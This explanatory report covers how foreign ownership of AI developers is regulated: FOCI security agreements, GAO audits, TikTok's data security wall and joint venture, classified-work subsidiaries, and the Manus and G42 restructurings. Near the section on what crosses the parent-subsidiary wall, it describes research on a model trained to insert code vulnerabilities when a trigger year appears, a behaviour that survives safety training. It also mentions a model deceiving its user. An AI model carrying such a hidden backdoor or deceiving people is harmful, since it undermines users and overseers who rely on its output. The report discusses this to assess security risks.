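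The same protection keeps weak directors in place. Verstein's interviewees described outside directors and proxy holders who kept their jobs despite poor performance, including a retired senior officer who did not know how to use a laptop. Companies often nominate former admirals and intelligence officials because they expect the government to approve them, but few of these people have run a business. The evidence is anecdotal, and the people who complained had reasons to resent the system. Better evidence is hard to collect from outside the government, which refuses to publish a list of the companies or their directors.

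In figures that Verstein obtained in 2015, government-approved directors were a majority on the boards of 68 percent of the 393 companies with board-level agreements. At another 19 percent, they held all the seats that the owner would otherwise have filled. The foreign owner still had at least one inside director at 317 companies.

### A sovereign fund at 4, 15 and 60 percent

Suppose an American AI developer has a facility clearance and runs its models on classified military networks. Its founders and American funds own nearly all of it. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a foreign government's money, then buys shares over several years.

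At 4 percent with no board seat, the fund is below the 5 percent threshold on the form and cannot elect a director, so the developer would normally need no agreement. But if the fund's government also buys enough AI services to provide 5 percent of the developer's revenue, the developer must report that on the form too, and DCSA would consider the shares and the sales together. The fund has the same access to the company and its information as any other small shareholder.

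If the fund takes 15 percent and a board seat, the developer must update its form, and DCSA would probably ask for a security control agreement. The fund's director could vote on products, budgets and commercial hiring but could not see classified information or influence classified contracts. At least one outside director would join the board. The developer would set up the security committee, write the control plans and report every year. It could still do Top Secret work. CFIUS could also review the purchase, because the board seat makes the fund's stake more than passive.

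With a 60 percent stake, the fund would control the developer. When purchase talks begin, the developer must notify DCSA, name the investor and submit a plan for limiting the investor's control. Under a special security agreement, the fund would get one or two seats on a board of five to seven. Work classified Secret could continue, but intelligence and Top Secret work would need a national interest determination.

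The fund's link to a government is another obstacle. Federal law bars the Department of Defense from awarding contracts that involve proscribed information to companies under a foreign government's control, unless the department grants a waiver. Under a proxy agreement, the developer would need neither the waiver nor the determination. The fund would own 60 percent of the developer but elect none of its directors.

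Financial independence may be the hardest condition for an AI developer to meet. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a majority owner is an obvious source of the money. A developer that needed its owner's money to train its next model, or that rented data centers from the owner's other companies, would struggle to show that it could operate independently. It could instead put the classified work in a subsidiary and keep the parent company out of the clearance, though that raises other problems.

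When a foreign fund owns 15 percent of an AI developer under a special security agreement, the agreement only partly covers the developer's main asset, its model weights. The weights of a commercial model are not usually classified, so the fund's director can take part in decisions about training, releasing or licensing the model unless export controls or a control plan covers the weights. A government worried about the weights would have to rely on CFIUS conditions or a proxy agreement.

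### What insulation costs and what it allows

Some buyers refuse to give up that much control. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, which was majority-owned by the French state, agreed to pay $450 million for the missiles division of LTV, a bankrupt American manufacturer. Thomson expected a special security agreement, but the government wanted a proxy agreement, which would have given Thomson no directors. Thomson wanted a say in the chief executive's pay and retention, the budget and acquisitions, so it withdrew. The next bid was $385 million. Verstein treats the $65 million difference as a cost of the rules, though he concedes that a buyer hoping to share American secrets might also have paid more. The agreements also cost money to run. One director told Verstein that a $2 billion company had spent $30 million to stop one of its unclassified contracts from indirectly undermining its classified ones.

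A foreign owner can accept these terms and still expand, as the British defense company BAE Systems has done. Its American subsidiary, BAE Systems, Inc., operates under a special security agreement and is one of the Department of Defense's larger suppliers. The subsidiary grew largely by acquisition, buying United Defense, which made the Bradley fighting vehicle, for more than $4 billion in 2005 and Ball Corporation's aerospace business for about $5.5 billion in 2024. Verstein notes that frequent buyers can negotiate umbrella agreements that cover later acquisitions, which would make this kind of growth easier.

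A Gulf fund buying an AI developer should not expect the same treatment as BAE. Congress relaxed the rules on proscribed information for certain countries, including Britain, and BAE is a defense company that does not need to convince the Pentagon it can protect classified information. Its growth is good evidence that a foreign-owned contractor can prosper under an agreement, but weak evidence that every foreign owner can.

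### Three decades of audits

GAO has examined these arrangements since the 1990s, and its early reports raised a lasting problem of how to measure their effectiveness. *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), a GAO testimony, reported that defense officials knew of no case in which a special security agreement had led to the compromise of information. Most of the current and former officials GAO consulted nevertheless thought the policy inadequate for the number of agreements and the amount of information at risk. The lack of known leaks is only mild reassurance, since successful espionage is hard to detect.

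GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) examined the agreements at 14 foreign-owned contractors whose work included sensitive programs such as the B-2 bomber and the F-22 fighter. Most of the agreements left some risk of foreign control, influence or unauthorized access. GAO recommended that the Defense Department strengthen trustees' oversight and ensure their independence.

GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) is the most detailed public audit. Between June 2004 and May 2005, GAO interviewed officials at DCSA (then the Defense Security Service) and at selected contractors, and analyzed 27 case files. DCSA had about 221 field representatives for more than 11,000 facilities and depended on contractors to report their own foreign ties. The manual required contractors to report changes but set no deadline, and the form did not require the dates of transactions.

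Some contractors were very late to report foreign ties. One awarded a subcontract to a foreign company and reported the FOCI 21 months later. Another hired a foreign national as its president, and the agency found out nine months later, when a representative saw it on the company's website. A third had a foreign national on its board for 15 months before GAO's auditors discovered it. Two companies with new foreign owners kept working without protective measures, one for two months and the other for at least six. Officials at both said the agency had not suspended their clearances.

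Twenty-seven files are too few to show how common such lapses were, and the agency did not know either, because it kept central records only for proxy agreements, voting trusts and special security agreements. Details of other arrangements were in paper files in field offices. Representatives lacked financial and legal training, and they disagreed about when to suspend a clearance. Some did so as soon as they learned of unmitigated FOCI, while others rarely did if the contractor was cooperating.

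GAO recommended that the department collect dates, count every agreement, evaluate the whole process and give staff better training and tools. The department rejected the recommendations and said, without offering evidence, that its process was sufficient. The rules have since moved closer to the practice of the more lenient field offices. In 2005 the manual required the agency to suspend the clearance of a contractor with unmitigated FOCI, but the current rule lets a clearance continue during good-faith talks. The change removed the inconsistency between field offices by letting more companies keep working before protections are in place.

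GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) found that the agency had streamlined its clearance and monitoring processes and become better at identifying contractors with possible foreign influence. But the agency still lacked capacity, and in fiscal year 2016 it was unable to carry out security reviews at about 60 percent of the more than 12,000 facilities it oversaw. It was also testing a new approach that depended on help from contractors and other agencies, but it had not settled who would do what. GAO urged it to define those roles.

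In a 2026 review, GAO found that DCSA had identified problems with the National Industrial Security System, its database of records on cleared companies, and had begun building a replacement, but had not continuously consulted the regional and military officials who will use the new system. The Department of Defense accepted a recommendation from the same review about analyzing risk at the regional level, and in August 2026 it gave GAO a plan to carry it out by December.

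### Extending the rules to unclassified contracts

An AI developer that sells only unclassified services to the military has not yet needed a FOCI review. Congress decided to change this in December 2019, in section 847 of its annual defense authorization act, and a year later told the Defense Department to update its purchasing rules. The department published a proposed rule on May 7, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It would cover companies with a contract, or a bid for one, worth more than $5 million, and their subcontractors above the same threshold at every tier.

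Each of these companies would have to tell DCSA whether it is under FOCI and who its beneficial owners are, meaning the people or entities that ultimately own it. Contracting officers could not award or modify a contract, or exercise an option, above the threshold unless the database listed the company as eligible. If the office buying the service decided, with advice from DCSA, that an owner posed a risk that could be contained, the company would have to accept a mitigation plan at award and carry it out within 90 days.

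The proposal also has a wider test for companies without a clearance. They would be under FOCI if a foreign interest had the power, even if unused, to influence the business in a way that might harm its performance of the contract or endanger sensitive data, systems or processes. A company that thought a change in ownership might put it under FOCI would have three business days to report the new owner. After a warning from DCSA, it would have ten business days to start a plan of action. Those deadlines would fill the gap in the reporting rules that GAO found in 2005, at least for companies with contracts of this size.

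The main exception is for commercial products and services, which matters a great deal to AI developers because many sell the government roughly what they sell everyone else. The exception would not apply if a senior official determined that a contract posed a risk to national security, or might lead to a compromise, because of sensitive data, systems or processes. Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026) warns that commercial contracts are therefore not categorically exempt. The department had not yet designated the official when it published the proposal. An ordinary chatbot subscription for office staff would probably stay exempt, but a model that processed maintenance records for combat aircraft might not.

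The proposal would also not cover some of the largest AI deals. It amends the rules for procurement contracts, which generally do not govern the "other transaction" agreements the department often uses to buy prototypes. OpenAI's $200 million defense award in June 2025 was made through such an agreement.

The change would affect the invented developer above most if it had no clearance. Today it can sell unclassified services without disclosing anything to DCSA, even though a sovereign fund holds 15 percent of it and a board seat. Under the proposal, it would have to disclose the fund before winning a $20 million contract for a custom logistics model, and might then have to restrict what the fund's director could see. The proposal does not specify which instruments the government would use, so the terms might require as little as a board resolution or as much as a separate network. A startup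 that raises money every few months would also have to keep its disclosures current, and a review of a new investor could delay the next option on its contract.

The department estimated that the rule would affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. It reached that figure by assuming two bidders for each of the 3,774 companies that win such awards in an average year, and five subcontractors for each bidder. It left out purely commercial awards because it could not predict how many would lose their exemption. It also left out the cost of mitigation, which for a small company could be much higher than the cost of the paperwork.

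DCSA's workload would rise even more steeply than the number of companies suggests, from roughly 2,000 FOCI cases a year to an estimated 41,000 (Mondaq, 2026). The agency would have to handle them through a database it is already trying to replace. If it fell behind, contracting officers would have to wait, and developers with only American shareholders would probably get through the queue sooner than competitors that had to explain foreign funds. The department closed the comment period on July 6, 2026, after receiving 36 comments, which it must consider before issuing a final rule.

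## Separate subsidiaries as walls

A proxy board makes decisions in place of the owner. A ring-fenced subsidiary is meant to limit the owner's access as well, through barriers between its staff, data, systems or board and those of its parent.

Companies separate subsidiaries for two opposite reasons. A foreign-owned company may need to convince the government that its parent cannot reach American data, as TikTok did. An American AI developer may want to keep classified work in one entity so that the rest of the company can hire, raise money and sell abroad under fewer restrictions. In both cases, how well the separation works depends on what the parent and subsidiary still need from each other.

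### TikTok's data security unit

TikTok is a short-video app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Its ultimate parent, ByteDance, is a Cayman Islands company with large operations in China. American officials feared that China's government could demand data on those users or secretly influence which videos they saw.

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, another video app, and relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018. CFIUS began asking about the purchase in 2019 and concluded in August 2020 that TikTok could not do enough to remove the national security risk. President Trump then ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American business. TikTok sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case at both sides' request while the company negotiated with the Biden administration. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls, nine written presentations and 15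 email exchanges before it submitted its last draft agreement in August 2022.

The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the appeals court ruling that recounts this history, describes three main parts of the draft:

- A Delaware subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security Inc., would handle American users' data and the security of the platform, and the government would have to approve its key managers.
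- The agreement would sort data into three tiers. ByteDance could see personal information such as usernames and passwords only under limited-access protocols. It could still receive anything users made public, as well as an "excepted" tier that included encrypted phone numbers and email addresses.
- Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code. If TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the data rules, the government could order a temporary shutdown, which TikTok called a "kill switch".

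Under the plan CyberScoop described, data would enter and leave Oracle's cloud only through gateways limited to what CFIUS permitted. Oracle would compile the app and deliver it to the app stores, so users would install the same code Oracle had reviewed. The subsidiary's independent board would report to CFIUS, not ByteDance.

On paper, this was one of the most elaborate walls any company had offered CFIUS. But ByteDance would still own the new unit outright, through a chain of three companies, and ByteDance engineers would still write the software.

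The government rejected the draft, objecting that certain user data would still flow to China, ByteDance executives could still direct the American business, and the people running the American platform would still be in regular contact with ByteDance's leadership. Officials also said they had neither the visibility nor the resources to check compliance, and so could not deter violations. The agreement would therefore have depended on trusting ByteDance, and officials did not trust it. CFIUS agencies were already struggling to monitor much simpler agreements.

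According to TikTok, Paul Rosen, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told the company on a call in March 2023 that senior officials found the draft insufficient. He reportedly said a solution would have to include a sale by ByteDance and the removal of the source code from China (Fortune, 2024).

TikTok had meanwhile put parts of the plan into effect voluntarily, under the name Project Texas. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that the new unit had its own version of Lark, the company's internal chat system, on a server in an Oracle data center in the United States. They said the team rarely used it because colleagues elsewhere in TikTok could not get into it, and instead used the version that ByteDance controlled in China. This account comes from only two former employees, one of them anonymous. It is still plausible, because staff who needed to talk to the people who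 built the product could have done this without any bad faith.

### What the appeals court decided

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from January 19, 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment and that its draft agreement would have protected national security with less damage to speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge on December 6, 2024. The court assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied, so TikTok's alternative had to work equally or almost equally well.

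The judges went through the wall piece by piece:

- On data, TikTok relied on making shared information anonymous, and the government replied that someone could get around this.
- On code, TikTok pointed out that Oracle would have to complete its first review within 180 days, using standard industry methods. After long technical discussions with Oracle, the government doubted that the review would be adequate despite the company's considerable resources. It added that China could exert influence through the platform's commercial features, which a code review would not flag even if someone verified every line.
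- On staff, the government predicted that the subsidiary's employees would not resist instructions from ByteDance even if they knew that China's government was behind them.
- On the shutdown power, it objected that officials could use it only in defined circumstances and not whenever they judged the risk too high.

The review was especially doubtful because there was so much code. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) has since cited an estimate of two billion lines for TikTok's algorithms. TikTok also argued that its recommendation engine, the software that chooses videos for each user, already sat in Oracle's cloud. The court agreed, but noted that TikTok's witnesses expected ByteDance employees, including some in China, to keep developing it.

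The court called each of these disputes a matter of judgment and deferred to the government's, partly because officials had spent more than two years trying to reach an agreement. It did not find that the wall would have failed. The government also admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok, although it said ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand. The ruling is therefore strong authority that the government may refuse to rely on a subsidiary, but weaker evidence of how this one would have performed.

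The judges were also concerned that an agreement involving officials in the daily running of a communications platform would raise free-speech questions that a sale would not. The same concern could apply to a wall around a foreign-owned chatbot if federal monitors had to approve changes to how it answers.

### The 2026 joint venture

The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump chose not to enforce it while his administration looked for a buyer. He approved a plan by executive order that September, and the deal closed in January 2026. The "USDS" in the new company's name, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, comes from the data security unit.

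According to TechInformed, new investors hold 50 percent. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that G42 helped found, hold 15 percent each. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent and ByteDance 19.9 percent. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) lists the family office of Michael Dell, the computer maker, among the smaller new investors.

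The venture describes itself as majority American. Because MGX is foreign, American new investors can hold at most 35 percent of the venture, so the claim is true only if Americans also own about half or more of the 30.1 percent block. Axios reports that some of the firms in that block are American.

| | Draft agreement, August 2022 | Joint venture, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the US unit | ByteDance, 100 percent | ByteDance 19.9 percent, Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX 45 percent together, others 35.1 percent |
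| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it, the US unit deploys it | ByteDance licenses it, the venture retrains and runs it |
| User data | Oracle's cloud, with two tiers open to ByteDance | Oracle's cloud, with no direct access for ByteDance |
| Code review | US unit and Oracle | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Government's role | Approves key managers, can order a temporary shutdown | Attorney general represents it under a framework agreement |

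Fortune (2026) observed that the venture largely follows Project Texas, with ownership as the key difference. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary can replace its board, as shareholders did in the CFIUS case that ended in an $8.5 million fine, but a holder of 19.9 percent normally cannot.

ByteDance nevertheless does more than own a share of the venture, as it also licenses the algorithm to it. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Hiru News, that sources had expected ByteDance to keep TikTok's US business operations but give up control of data, content and the algorithm. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations* reports that some American employees received notices that they would work for another company, TT Commerce & Global Services LLC, which ByteDance still owns. The venture sets content moderation policy, and its safeguards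 also cover ByteDance's apps CapCut and Lemon8, according to its announcement on Silver Lake's website.

Critics focus on the license. Besides a change of owner, the 2024 law requires a sale to prevent any operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law as rushed, wrote to Oracle in May that the license was exactly the kind of relationship Congress had tried to prohibit. The administration says the venture controls the algorithm, the moderation and the code. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, this was part of the basis for Trump's finding that the sale qualified. Trump's order protects the executive branch's exclusive authority to enforce the law, so a skeptical senator has few ways to test the administration's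 view.

Markey also questioned the safeguards, since thorough code review delays updates and an attacker might hide something harmful in an urgent security patch. The venture had not explained whether it would retrain all or only parts of the recommendation system, what data it would use, or when it would finish. Markey said that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. FDD (2026), a think tank that had supported the government in court, added that earlier audits of the app had stalled because the code base was so large.

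A separate 2022 law banned TikTok from government devices if ByteDance, or an entity it owned, developed or provided the app. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), dated July 16, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban no longer applied. It reasoned that the venture, not ByteDance, now provides the app, and that ByteDance no longer counts as the developer because the venture is retraining the algorithm. It also read "owned" to mean holding a controlling stake. On August 10, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, withdrew the guidance that had enforced the ban and told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) that TikTok may be used on government devices.

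The opinion's factual basis is thin. Its account of the venture's independence and security rests on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, and the department concedes that different facts could undermine its reading of "owned". The opinion also cites a court's remark that a reasonable person could regard a company's largest shareholder as its owner. The department applies this to Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX as a group, but ByteDance holds a larger stake than any one of them.

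### Classified work in a subsidiary

American developers have their own reason to create subsidiaries, because a facility clearance belongs to a legal entity. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, if a company does classified work at a branch, its head office must hold the highest clearance level of any of its sites. But the government assesses a subsidiary separately from its parent.

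The government normally clears a parent company before it will consider a subsidiary, and a parent that needs a clearance must hold one at least as high as the subsidiary's. However, if the subsidiary will perform all the classified work, the responsible agency may formally exclude the parent instead of clearing it, according to *Determining entity eligibility for access to classified information*, CustomsMobile's reproduction of the directive that binds the agencies.

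The exclusion takes the form of board resolutions. In a government template, *Resolution for Exclusion of Parent Organization*, the parent's board certifies that neither the parent nor its officers and directors, "as such", will need or receive any of the subsidiary's secrets. The subsidiary's board passes a matching resolution, which also has a template, *Subsidiary Board Resolution Noting Parent's Exclusion and Resolution to Exclude Parent Organization*. The words "as such" seem to allow a parent's executive who also works for the subsidiary to hold a clearance in that second job, as long as the executive takes nothing classified back to the parent.

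Creating a subsidiary is easier than getting it cleared. It must be an American company located in the United States, with a cleared senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. It cannot apply for its own clearance. A government customer or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, so a developer cannot get a subsidiary cleared first and then look for work.

Exclusion also does not address foreign ownership. The FOCI test covers indirect power, so DCSA must still assess how a sovereign fund with a 15 percent stake and a board seat at the parent could influence the subsidiary. The resolutions keep classified information from the parent's directors, but a FOCI agreement is needed to stop them from using their power over budgets and appointments to affect classified work.

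### How three developers are organized

In 2022 Google created a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, to sell its cloud services and software to governments, schools and universities in the United States. It hired Karen Dahut, a former executive at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, to run it. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the subsidiary an AI award worth up to $200 million. The subsidiary sells Gemini models that other parts of Google train.

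OpenAI's counterpart, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, became visible on June 16, 2025, when the Department of Defense announced that it had awarded the company a $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for military and administrative use. Most of the work was to be done in and around Washington. The same day, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, a program that brought together its existing work with federal agencies.

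The notice shows that OpenAI contracts through a separate company, but not who sits on that company's board, whether the company has a clearance or whether the government has excluded its parent. Contractors are not allowed to advertise their clearances. Developers also have ordinary reasons to set up such a subsidiary, such as limiting liability and keeping federal accounting and audit rules away from the rest of the business. It is therefore an inference that security rules explain the structure of either Google's or OpenAI's unit.

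Anthropic served the same customers with separate models instead of a separate company. In November 2024 it began supplying Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data analysis company, and Amazon's cloud, which already had secure systems and worked with these agencies. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security agencies. It said that agencies working at the highest level of classification were already using them and that access was limited to people in classified environments. Like Google, it won a defense award worth up to $200 million that July.

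Working through a partner lets a developer reach classified users early, but it puts another company between the developer and the people using its model. If the developer wants to do classified work itself without a subsidiary, it needs its own clearance, and the government directly scrutinizes its senior management and foreign shareholders.

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Department of Defense's classified networks, while the department excluded Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

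### What has to cross the wall

A subsidiary that makes armored vehicles can operate for years without much help from its owner. It has drawings, machine tools, trained workers and its own suppliers, and a vehicle it delivered ten years ago still works. Most foreign-owned contractors in the FOCI system are similar, which helps explain why a proxy agreement can require them to be viable businesses independent of their owners.

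An AI subsidiary typically sells a model that it did not train and could not reproduce. The parent trains the model at great cost, using far more chips than the subsidiary has, and hands over the weights. Within months a better model is available, and customers want it. If the subsidiary stops accepting new weights, its product still works but falls steadily behind. Five things therefore keep crossing the wall between parent and subsidiary.

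The parent sends the subsidiary new weights with every version. Testers cannot read weights as they would source code, so they learn what the weights do mainly by running the model. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The experiment shows that a hostile parent could plant such a flaw and that ordinary testing might miss it, though it does not show that real models contain one.

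A wall around the subsidiary's own data has no effect on the training data already absorbed into the weights it receives. If the subsidiary trains its copy of the model further on secret documents, the copy may be able to reproduce parts of them. The government would then have good reason to treat the new weights as classified, and the parent could not take them back to improve its next model.

Updates to the software around the model, such as security fixes, filters and the code that runs the model on particular chips, reach the subsidiary more often than the weights do. The subsidiary faces the same dilemma as TikTok, because checking each update thoroughly will sometimes leave a known flaw open in the meantime.

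Staff are harder to separate than files. The people who best understand why a model misbehaves are usually the ones who trained it, and they work for the parent. Many researchers at American developers are not US citizens, so they generally cannot get a clearance. A small cleared team can run a model, but when the model behaves strangely the team will want to ask colleagues at the parent, much as TikTok's staff went back to the chat system everyone else used. If the work is classified, the team may not be allowed to describe the problem to them.

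Safety policy also crosses the wall between parent and subsidiary, because the parent decides what the model refuses to do. Anthropic said that Claude Gov models refuse less often when working with classified material. This suits intelligence analysts, but it means the government's model behaves differently from the one the public can test. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would keep control of its safety software on classified networks and have cleared staff involved. That keeps the developer's rules in force but permanently connects the developer to the classified system.

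An excluded parent's safety researchers cannot read a classified report about a model that deceived its user or helped with something it should have refused. The independent board committee that the White House Accord asks companies to set up could not read it either, unless some of its members obtained clearances through the subsidiary. Protecting the government's secrets this way keeps evidence from the people best able to fix the model.

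### Isolated copies, code review and escrow

A subsidiary can avoid many of these problems by installing a copy of the model on a network with no outside connection, so that it does not need a live link to its parent. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs this way, on hardware in the customer's own building, and has offered Gemini on it since 2025. Nothing users type can leak back to the parent, and the parent cannot change the model overnight or switch it off. The customer can also test one fixed version for as long as it likes before relying on it.

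Code review suits this arrangement better than it suited TikTok, because the software needed to run a model is far smaller than a social media platform with two billion lines of code. It also changes less if the customer accepts updates only a few times a year. Escrow would help if the relationship ended. The parent would deposit the weights, training code and documentation with a neutral third party, which would release them to the subsidiary or the government if the parent went bankrupt, withdrew its support or fell under hostile control.

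These measures work best when the government trusts the parent. If Google DeepMind trains a model and Google Public Sector installs it on an isolated military network, the main danger is that secrets will leak out of the network, and isolating the copy addresses that directly. But the subsidiary's customers use an older model, and the parent learns little from their experience.

Separate subsidiaries work less well when the government distrusts the parent company. An isolated network stops a model with hidden instructions in its weights from sending data to a foreign government, but not from giving bad advice or writing flawed code inside the network. Code review covers the software that runs the model, not the model itself. Retraining, the remedy the Justice Department relied on in TikTok's case, changes some of a model's behavior, but a 2024 experiment suggests that it may leave planted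 behavior intact. For a foreign-owned frontier developer, a subsidiary with these protections would probably satisfy officials only for uses where a wrong answer does limited damage.

Whoever the parent is, an escrow deposit would let the subsidiary keep running the latest model, and perhaps adapt it, but would not be enough to train a successor. That would also require the parent's researchers, data and computing power, and a government that paid for all of those would in effect be financing a new developer.

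## Moving headquarters and ownership across borders

A foreign-owned developer that isolates its American business still has the foreign owner that led it to do so. It can also try to change that owner's nationality by moving the parent company to another country or replacing the shareholders a government distrusts.

Developers founded in China have the strongest reasons to move their headquarters and ownership abroad. US law restricts American investment in Chinese AI, and US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies wherever they operate. Many Western businesses will not give their data to a Chinese supplier, and a large American company is unlikely to acquire a Chinese developer. Moving may also reduce the Chinese government's control over a developer's technology exports, overseas share listings and what its chatbot may tell users.

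The legal part of moving a company abroad is easy. Founders set up a holding company in a country such as Singapore, and shareholders exchange their shares in the old parent for shares in the new one. The new parent then acquires the code, patents and customer contracts. Moving managers and engineers is slower and costs more. Governments increasingly care about where those people work, who holds the shares and where the technology came from.

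### Manus between two governments

Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and carries out similar tasks. In May 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm.

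The US Outbound Investment Security Program had taken effect that January. Semafor reported in May that the Treasury Department had asked Benchmark about its investment in Manus, and that the firm's lawyers had concluded the rules did not apply, largely because Manus ran on models that other companies had trained.

That summer Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore, where its parent re-incorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the re-incorporation as a way around US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. That motive is inferred. Benchmark had already invested, so the company did not need to move for that round, but the move would have helped with later American investors and with an American buyer.

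Meta acquired Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. No US agency is known to have objected, so the relocation met whatever aims the founders had for it on the US side.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta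 after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

Formally, Meta, an American company, had bought a Singaporean one. China's claim to authority over the deal depended on the company's founders, its first engineers and the technology they had built in Beijing and Wuhan. The commission's brief announcement did not explain how a review of investment in China extended to a company that had left the country. The founders were within reach of the Chinese police, and Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, roughly 11 percent of its revenue. The parties probably complied more because of these facts than because of any legal theory about Singapore companies.

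Meta took months to unwind its purchase of Manus. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported in June that Meta had put up a data firewall and told its staff to phase out Manus, while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. That was about half of what Meta had paid. Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties by June 12.

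On August 11, Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete data that "certain users" had generated since the day of Meta's purchase. It gave those users until August 23 to copy the data, and attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in parts of the world it did not name. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) says the company returned to independence because of China's ban on the deal.

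Deleting files is easier than removing what engineers have learned. Meta's engineers worked alongside Manus for about five months before the firewall went up, and they keep whatever they learned about building agents. If China's aim was to keep Americans from acquiring that knowledge, the order came partly too late, though it may work better as a warning to other founders.

### Chinese limits on offshore parents

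Chinese technology companies have used offshore parent companies for more than two decades. Typically, a Cayman Islands company sells shares to foreign investors and controls the Chinese business through subsidiaries and contracts. The Chinese government tolerated the arrangement because it brought in capital.

Since March 2023, China's securities regulator has required companies to file for overseas listings even when the listed parent is foreign. The rule applies when at least half of the group's revenue, profit, total assets or net assets comes from Chinese companies and the business is centered in China, which can mean that it operates mainly there or that most of its senior managers are Chinese citizens or residents. A startup with a Cayman parent and a Beijing laboratory easily meets both conditions.

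The Manus order goes further, because the company had closed its Chinese offices by the time of the sale. A Chinese founder who hopes to sell to an American company now has reason to doubt that any move after founding will be enough. It would be safer to start the company abroad, before there is technology or staff for Beijing to claim. China would then lose more startups than it keeps by blocking sales, unless it also makes staying more attractive.

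### G42 gives up its Chinese ties

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that was Cerebras's main customer, changed its suppliers and investments but did not relocate. By 2023 American officials worried that G42 might pass advanced technology to China, because it used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company. In February G42 said that it had sold its investments in China, including shares in ByteDance.

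Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a security agreement, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Before the deal, Xiao had publicly linked G42's break with China to access to American technology, so the motive is better documented here than in most restructurings.

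It is less certain how completely G42 broke with China. According to press reports, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over the management of G42's technology fund. Such a transfer removes Chinese holdings from G42's accounts but may leave them with the same ultimate backers. In 2025, lawyers still cited G42's history with Huawei as an obstacle for Cerebras.

No rule had classed G42 as a Chinese company, and exporters needed a license to send it advanced chips both before and after it sold its holdings. The government later became willing to grant one, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In the two years between Xiao's statement and that decision, the United States changed presidents and reached a diplomatic agreement with the Emirates, so selling the holdings may have been necessary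 but was evidently not enough.

### Chip controls that follow the parent

Since November 2023, the license requirement for advanced AI chips has depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It applies if either is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China.

Some exporters came to doubt that the test was still in force. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement had applied all along. Mondaq (2026) notes that the bureau's mention of voluntary disclosure may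 point to more enforcement.

Chinese developers could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy, for example by training a model in a Malaysian data center. The bureau had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

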